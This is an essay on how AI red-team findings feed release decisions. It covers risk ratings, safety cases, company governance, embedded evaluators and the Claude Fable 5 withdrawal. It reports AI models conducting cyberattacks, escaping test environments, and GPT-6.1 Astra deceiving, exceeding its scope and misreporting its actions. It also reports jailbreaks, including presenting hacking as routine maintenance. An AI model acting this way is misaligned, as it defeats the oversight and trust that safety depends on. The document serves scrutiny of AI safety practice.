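Ten months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

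Raising the rating was reasonable even though none of the incidents was a catastrophe, because a developer that discovers a serious failure should raise its estimate of how many others it has missed. But readers who see only the two labels can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold, and that difference matters a great deal when the risk is of a catastrophe.

The argument behind the label is more informative. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the second kind into pervasive misalignment and misalignment that appears only in some contexts:

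| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards for the last row, so its case there depends heavily on whether such misalignment really is "very unlikely". Its evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Individually, two of these support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

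Four weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each piece alone cuts the odds by a factor of three, to a probability of 25%. All four together cut the odds by a factor of 81, to a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four have the same blind spot, the last three add nothing and the probability stays at 25%.

Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would directly weaken the alignment tests. It could also weaken the evidence from earlier models if they seemed well behaved because they recognised their tests.

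### A right conclusion and a justified one

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or the alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

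Mowshowitz heads his discussion of the review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but a manager who remembered only the second half would miss why METR's agreement might not last.

Suppose the shop's managers call the risk of refund fraud low because they trust the fraud filter. An outside reviewer agrees that the risk is low, but only because the agent can't refund more than $20. If the shop raises the limit to $500, the reviewer would want to reconsider the decision, but the managers would see no reason to, since the filter hasn't changed.

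How long a rating holds depends on the reason for it. If Anthropic's models were safe because they were well aligned, the rating might still apply to a more capable successor trained in the same way, but if they were safe because they weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, it could stop applying with the next model.

METR's doubt about the methods also affects how much anyone can learn from the rating. Suppose an assessment would give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating would multiply the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.80). The risk may well be low, but the assessment adds little evidence that it is.

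Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could easily have trusted the monitoring too much.

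Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. For the August edition, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is twice the pace of progress before AI sped up the work. Anthropic had concluded that the models had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before.

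OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out. A developer that always did this would probably have treated this threshold as crossed too. Two companies could therefore announce different results from the same evidence because their safety margins differ, so a statement of residual risk should include the margin.

The statement of remaining risk should also carry a version number. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. Anyone who cites an outside review has to check which version the reviewers read.

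### How a safety case connects a test to a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is specific enough for somebody to test. For the refund agent, the main claim could be that wrongful refunds will cost the shop no more than $20,000 a month:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
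|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $150 | The limit is in ordinary code, and testers could not get around it | A change to the payment system |
| The known trick works at most 4% of the time | 10 successes in 500 tries | A better version of the trick |
| Fraudsters make at most 2,000 attempts a month | Last year's fraud records | Somebody posts the trick online |
| Automatic refunds stop at $2,000 a day | A program requested 100 refunds in an hour | A refund route that the cap does not cover |
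| Staff notice unusual refunds by the next morning | A drill with invented refunds | Nobody covers for staff on holiday |

The first three claims limit the loss from the known trick to $12,000 a month. The last two limit the loss from an undiscovered flaw to $4,000, provided staff switch the agent off. The red team can test the first, second and fourth claims. It can't establish how many fraudsters will try or whether the finance staff read their reports, so a memo that cited only the red team would leave those two claims unsupported.

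The table also shows which claim a new finding affects. If a tester gets a refund through the shop's gift-card system, that undermines the claim about the cap, and the managers have to recalculate the total.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to build them as rigorously as the aviation and nuclear power industries do.

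According to a Chinese news summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. Red teams work mainly on containment, repeatedly attacking the sealed environments in which models train so that engineers can close the gaps. Tamper-proof logs let investigators check later what the agents did.

OpenAI also wants another team member to look for flaws in the case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report. The training team has to respond to that report. Auditors should get enough access to verify the case. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected training.

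The dissent report is probably the most useful of these for a red-team report as well. The people who write a safety case usually look for evidence that supports it, and a colleague whose job is to attack the argument may spot a missing claim that testing would not reveal. But the dissenter works for the same company and may not want to delay a launch either.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended this kind of control beyond training, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

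### What a safety case can hide

A long and orderly argument can look stronger than its weakest part. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers three threat models, but only misalignment gets a formal argument, as a LessWrong guide, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, points out. The sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons are less formal, so the report's length is a poor guide to how well Anthropic has supported each conclusion.

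Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing unflattering facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Readers need to know about such a case to judge how far to trust a claim that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe, even though one case doesn't refute that claim.

The report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. A model may well find real errors, but its approval can't count as independent evidence when the question is whether models like it are trustworthy.

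In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues more broadly that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. For example, developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She would rather have outside investigators form and test their own hypotheses than go through a company's safety case as a checklist.

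She also wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies they evaluated.

This goes too far if it means that developers should stop making safety cases. Critics can challenge specific claims in a flawed argument when the claims are numbered, as METR has done in its reviews, but they have little to challenge in "the remaining risk is low". Still, Cotra is right that a tidy structure can't make up for missing evidence.

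A red team sometimes can't publish its evidence, because the evidence includes working jailbreaks or information that would help a company's competitors. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

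Red-team reports could include a similar table. If a conclusion depends on a jailbreak that the testers can't publish, they can still name the conclusion, describe the kind of evidence behind it, and say who outside the company has seen the jailbreak.

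## Who decides, and by what rule

Somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, however well the report states it. Others can check that decision more easily if the decision-makers wrote down their rule before the red team reported.

### Why the threshold comes first

Managers who wait for the results before choosing a test can pick the one on which the agent did best. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing any one of five reasonable tests by luck. If the managers name one test in advance, they will wrongly release the agent 20% of the time. If they look at all five results and then decide which test matters, they will find a pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵, if the tests are independent). This can happen even when the managers are honest, because each test is a reasonable choice.

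*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives two more reasons to put a risk limit in writing. A company that never states how much risk it will tolerate still sets a level through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. A written limit also shows when the company later relaxes its standards. The paper recommends pairing each threshold for a model's danger with a required strength of safeguards, and pausing if the company can't achieve that strength. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise describes setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause.

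The main objection is that a threshold set early may measure the wrong thing. Companies hire red teams partly to find failures that nobody predicted, and nobody can set a limit for those in advance. OpenAI's governance framework addresses this by using preset test scores only as a sign that a model may have reached a new tier of risk. The company then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This lets it account for unexpected failures, but it could also choose whichever measure is convenient after seeing the results.

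An asymmetric rule avoids most of the problem. Managers may hold a product for any reason, including one the rule does not cover. They may release it only if it meets the written conditions or an authorized person records an exception.

### A rule for the refund agent

Before the red team started, the shop's managers could have agreed on this rule:

The agent does not launch while any known attack lets someone take another customer's money or personal data, however rarely the attack works. It also does not launch if wrongful refunds could cost the shop more than $20,000 in a bad month. If they could cost between $5,000 and $20,000, the agent may launch with a cap on losses that the red team has failed to get around, a named owner for the risk, and a repair date within 90 days. Below $5,000, it may launch without conditions. If the evidence does not settle which condition applies, the strictest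 one does. Only the chief executive may grant an exception. The request must be in writing, with the red-team leader's unedited opinion attached. An exception lasts up to 14 days, and the board gets a copy.

Suppose the testers find a trick that sends another customer's refund to the attacker's card. It works once in 400 tries, so even 2,000 attempts a month would cost only about $750. Condition 1 still blocks the launch. The sales director may fairly object that the shop could compensate the victims, but the time to raise that was when the managers were writing the rule. They can change the rule for the next release, but this one has to wait for a repair.

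The 20-minute trick from the risk statement takes only the shop's own money. A bad month would cost $16,000, including losses from an undiscovered flaw, so condition 3 applies. The agent may launch if the red team has tried and failed to get around the daily cap, the head of payments owns the risk, and the engineers commit to a repair date.

The agent also confirms to a tester that a stranger's order exists, but the tester runs out of time before learning whether the agent would reveal more. The managers can't tell whether this counts as taking personal data, so condition 4 blocks the launch. The sales director asks for an exception because a big sale starts on Monday. The red-team leader thinks one more day of testing would settle the question. The chief executive refuses the exception and pays for the extra day.

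### How US agencies accept risk

US federal agencies make the same kind of decision whenever they start using a computer system. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, last fully revised in 2018, different people do the main jobs.

An assessor tests the system's protections and reports which work. The system's owner then lists the open flaws in a "plan of action and milestones", with the repair tasks, the resources they need and a completion date for each. An authorising official, a senior manager who answers for the consequences, reads both documents and decides whether the system may operate. A deputy may do the preparation, but only the official may accept the risk. The decision can come with conditions and an end date.

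The best feature for AI companies to copy is the personal signature. An authorising official knows that investigators will trace the decision to them, whereas a committee can approve a launch without any member feeling responsible for it. The dated plan is also useful because it lets others check whether promised fixes were made on time.

But the framework sets no minimum standard for approval. An official can accept a long list of serious flaws, and the deadlines for fixing them can be pushed back. The framework defines who decides much better than it defines the rule they must follow, so an AI developer would also need something like the shop's five conditions.

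FedRAMP applies the same approach to cloud services. A company goes through one security review, and many agencies can reuse the results, but each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a new route that replaces much of the written description of a company's protections with automated checks. That year it also began to let companies give notice of many significant changes that had previously needed advance approval.

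Automated checks suit products that change every week. They can confirm that a setting is on, but not that a model will resist deceptive prompts. A FedRAMP authorisation covers the security of the service around a model, so an agency shouldn't treat it as a test of whether the model can be jailbroken.

### Sign-off at four AI companies

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework no longer fully describes how the company makes deployment decisions. The Safety Advisory Group still appears to make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and has had the authority to delay a release since 2024.

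Under the governance framework that OpenAI added in May 2026, the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. For EU purposes, the framework makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight. Material changes to the rules go to both the board committee and the Irish board, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

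In August, OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background: the company's models had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra might reach Critical, the framework's highest level for hacking. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it, so a rule that applied only at launch would come too late.

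The other three companies set out their procedures in documents from 2025: version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, so its row describes the earlier procedure.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees or can overrule | What the company records |
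|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board committee, which can delay a release | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would change that |
| Anthropic (2025) | Teams that write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive key decisions | The two reports, with internal and outside feedback |
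| Google DeepMind (2025) | Teams that write a safety case | A company governance body | Not specified | The safety case |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | Assessments before and after safeguards, and the case for release |

Anthropic's 2025 arrangement comes closest to the federal one, because it ties the decision to two identifiable people. Microsoft lets its executive officers delegate the decision, which NIST forbids. "Company leadership" and "a governance body" could each mean one person or several, so an outsider can't tell from these terms who accepted a particular risk.

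### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Three of the results bear directly on release decisions:

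- Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.
- Most companies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as a pause.
- The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft was one of three companies with 25%.

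The assessment treats red-teaming and risk modelling as parts of risk identification, for which the median score was 16%. Risk modelling means working out step by step how a weakness could lead to harm. Most companies scored near zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red-teaming. Without such a search and a risk model that can use its results, a surprising finding may reach decision-makers as an anecdote. The shop could get from its 20-minute trick to a figure of $12,000 a month only because it had estimates of how often the trick works and how many fraudsters would try it.

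Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So most companies could score much higher by adopting practices that others already use.

The scores cover only what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria also follow a framework that some of the scorers had proposed, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose points. OpenAI's 2026 rules came too late to be scored. These limits don't easily explain the missing veto rights, because a company that has decided who can stop a release could say so in one sentence.

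### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken.

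The public therefore learned which behaviour worried OpenAI and who explained the decision. That is more than most companies disclose about a product they never launch. But a comparison with the previous model doesn't set a threshold for how much worse the new model could have been and still been released.

OpenAI's published tiers don't supply the missing number. The loss-of-control tiers in its governance framework describe what a model can do, such as evade detection, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed on what it tended to do. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory.

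Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so the rule also cannot have been that a new model must never do worse than its predecessor on a safety test. There may be a good reason for treating the two cases differently. For example, classifiers outside the model can block many jailbreaks, whereas a model that misreports its own actions weakens the evidence its overseers rely on. But outsiders have to guess at the reason. To reconstruct the rule, they would need to know all three models' scores on the same tests, the pass marks, and when OpenAI set those marks.

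Even without a published rule, the decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that they would stop every launch they should.

### From research to staff use to release

By November, OpenAI had described a procedure in which a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time they move to a new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

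During research, OpenAI trains models in isolated environments without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape them. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Before employees outside the research environment can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, examines the alerts from staff use and has outside parties test its most capable models.

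Each stage produces evidence for the next. Months of ordinary work by employees can expose failures that testers would not think to look for. But staff use is also a deployment, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage inside the company, where it may have access to source code and other models. Ray quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe whether a model stays in the company or is released to users.

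A red-team report should name the deployment stage it is meant to support. Otherwise, a manager who inherits the report months later may mistake "safe enough for 200 engineers with monitoring" for "safe enough for the public". When a company shelves a product, it should also record whether employees may keep using it. The public knows that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach customers, but that doesn't show what happened to it inside OpenAI.

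### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers can publish freely but often see too little, while employees see nearly everything but work for the company whose product they judge. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to combine independence with access by bringing independent evaluators into their offices.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the staff's reports but can't veto the reports. It could veto METR's earlier review of the August risk report.

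OpenAI already had outside teams test early versions of its models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, this began with GPT-4, and the teams apply their own methods. The November agreements go further, and depending on the assessment they can cover source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The four organisations have different jobs:

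| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training |

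*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They accept no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

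How much an evaluator gains from inside access depends on the question. Someone testing for jailbreaks needs little more than an ordinary account, because that is what an attacker would have. Inside access is close to essential for detecting a failure like GPT-6.1 Astra's, because testing whether a model honestly reports its actions requires comparing its report with a log of what it did, and preferably also with its raw reasoning.

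In exchange, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model that OpenAI holds back is likely to stay internal, so the public would learn least about the models that were too unsafe to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee does receive the complete findings, which gives it evidence that doesn't come from the company's managers.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its evaluators can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, they may disclose that it declined. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research's account of a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the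 arrangement.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

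The assessments are still useful, although these criticisms are mostly right. An evaluator who sees the raw reasoning but must withhold some of the evidence can still refute a false claim that an outsider who never saw the reasoning could not. The arrangement would lose most of its value if evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had refused them.

None of these evaluators decides whether a model is deployed, which seems sensible because an evaluator with a veto would share responsibility for the launch and have a reason to defend it later. NIST also separates the assessor from the authorising official.

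### Dissent, redaction and commercial pressure

A red-team leader who disagrees with a release needs a way to tell the person who approves it, without a manager summarising the objection first. Under the shop's rule, every request for an exception includes the leader's unedited opinion. Including one with every release would be better, because a manager who classifies a finding as minor doesn't need to request an exception.

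EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and that disagreements about disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group. That group also recommends which safeguards a model needs, so it could have to decide whether to publicise the failure of a safeguard it had judged sufficient. It would be better to send disputed cases to the board committee, where Transluce can already take its disagreements with OpenAI.

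Redaction is a smaller problem inside a company than outside it, as long as the decision-maker gets an unredacted copy. A developer has good reasons to leave working attacks and trade secrets out of a published report, but these reasons don't apply to the person who accepts the risk. Mowshowitz quotes a useful limit from Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential evidence behind an unfavourable finding, and removing it can have nearly the same effect if readers no longer believe the conclusion.

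Commercial pressure is harder to document, because few people write down that they approved a launch to please investors. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and that the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, concludes that no single team now has a complete view of these risks. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says that the leaders for each subject report to Jain.

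According to both accounts, separate senior staff now handle biological risk and hacking. This could work well for findings within one subject but badly for a finding that spans two, such as an agent that hacks a laboratory's ordering system to obtain a pathogen, unless Jain or somebody under her has the job of combining the two.

OpenAI gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that it doesn't always put the launch first. According to EconoTimes, the company also acknowledges that stricter evidence requirements slow its releases. But one hold is weak evidence of how it would treat a closer case with more money at stake. In other high-risk industries, internal auditors and independent risk officers help keep commercial interests from overriding safety. Seven of the 12 companies in the 2025 assessment scored zero for involving internal audit. A simple precaution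 is to make sure the person who accepts the risk doesn't earn a bonus for launching on time.

### The US government's part in the decision

The US government has also had a say in some releases since June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which federal officials could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require licensing, so the company still formally decides whether to release a model.

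In practice the government has had more influence than that. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this works as a licensing system. That seems fair, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best product will find it hard to refuse a formally voluntary request.

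Nobody outside the government can check what rule it applies. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose how its AI testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A developer can't design its red-teaming to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and customers can't tell whether a delay reflects a dangerous finding, a backlog or a political dispute.

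Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most regulation, because the tests may use classified knowledge about weapons or hacking. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, which kinds of risk count, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

The government also influences how companies arrange outside testing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, a claim he finds plausible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to run tests before deployment and support independent assessments. A large developer may find it easier to comply with such a system than a small one would, but public tests would at least reduce the large developer's power to choose its own examiners.

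States can also intervene. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents had escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reports. If a court issues such an order, OpenAI will have to comply whatever its own advisory group recommends.

A release record should list any agency that examined the model, which version it received and when, what changes it requested, and whether the developer agreed. If the developer limits a release only because an agency asked, it should record that reason separately from the red team's findings. Otherwise, if the agency withdraws its request, managers may not know whether any safety reason for the limit remains.

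## The release, withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, took it offline on 12 June because of a government order, and brought it back on 1 July. It published its red-team evidence on the day of the release, so anyone can compare the testers' findings with what happened next.

### What the testers had found by 9 June

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products built on one model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has very strong hacking abilities and fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model.

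Most of the testers tried to complete a set of hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic had picked tasks that its older models could usually do, so a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, later for some multi-step attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
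| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five on another method | Exploited a Firefox flaw, but found no universal jailbreak |
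| 10a Labs | Mostly the same stand-in | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request succeeded |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic concluded from this that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

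Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. Outside organisations had also found none for long tasks, although the UK institute had "made progress towards one".

The system card discloses the weaknesses of this evidence well. Participants in the bounty couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and real attackers can do both. The 1,000 hours of testing were on Opus 4.8, whose probe differs from Fable 5's. The announcement cites the hours without mentioning this, so someone who read only the announcement would have overestimated how much Fable 5 itself had been tested.

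Two results in the table are compatible because they come from different kinds of attack. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and got nothing harmful out of Fable 5. The UK institute used an attack it had developed itself, and needed only a few hours to get answers about finding and exploiting flaws.

Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and a complete long attack seemed hard to achieve. But experts could find a narrow jailbreak in an afternoon, so "extremely difficult" overstated how hard those were to find.

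### A disputed jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents to prompt the model and posted screenshots of its answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. It also said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers.

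The first point is plausible, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but a screenshot might not include the notice. A log of which model produced each answer would have settled the matter, but the public had only screenshots from one side and conclusions from the other.

The two sides also needed a shared definition of "jailbreak". Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, but its launch announcement also mentions "more minor jailbreaks" that work only in very limited contexts. Pliny's result could be a minor jailbreak without being a true one.

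### From Amazon's report to the export-control order

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5 that week. The most detailed outside account of Amazon's work is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by its founder, Katie Moussouris. She read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her.

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as routine maintenance. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

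Anthropic's description of the finding changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) mentions only a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Flaws planted in new code also don't fit the description "previously known". Anthropic may have been describing a shorter demonstration the first time, but officials had some reason not to rely on the first summary from the company under scrutiny.

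The exploit code and Moussouris's test scripts may even be the same thing. An engineer can check that a vulnerability has been fixed by running a script that tries to exploit it, and an attacker could use the same script on software that hasn't been fixed.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

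The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone that evening.

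The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, likewise reports that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a copy seen by Reuters, reports that he named the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. He seems not to have explained how the reported jailbreak contributed to that risk.

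### The government's case for caution

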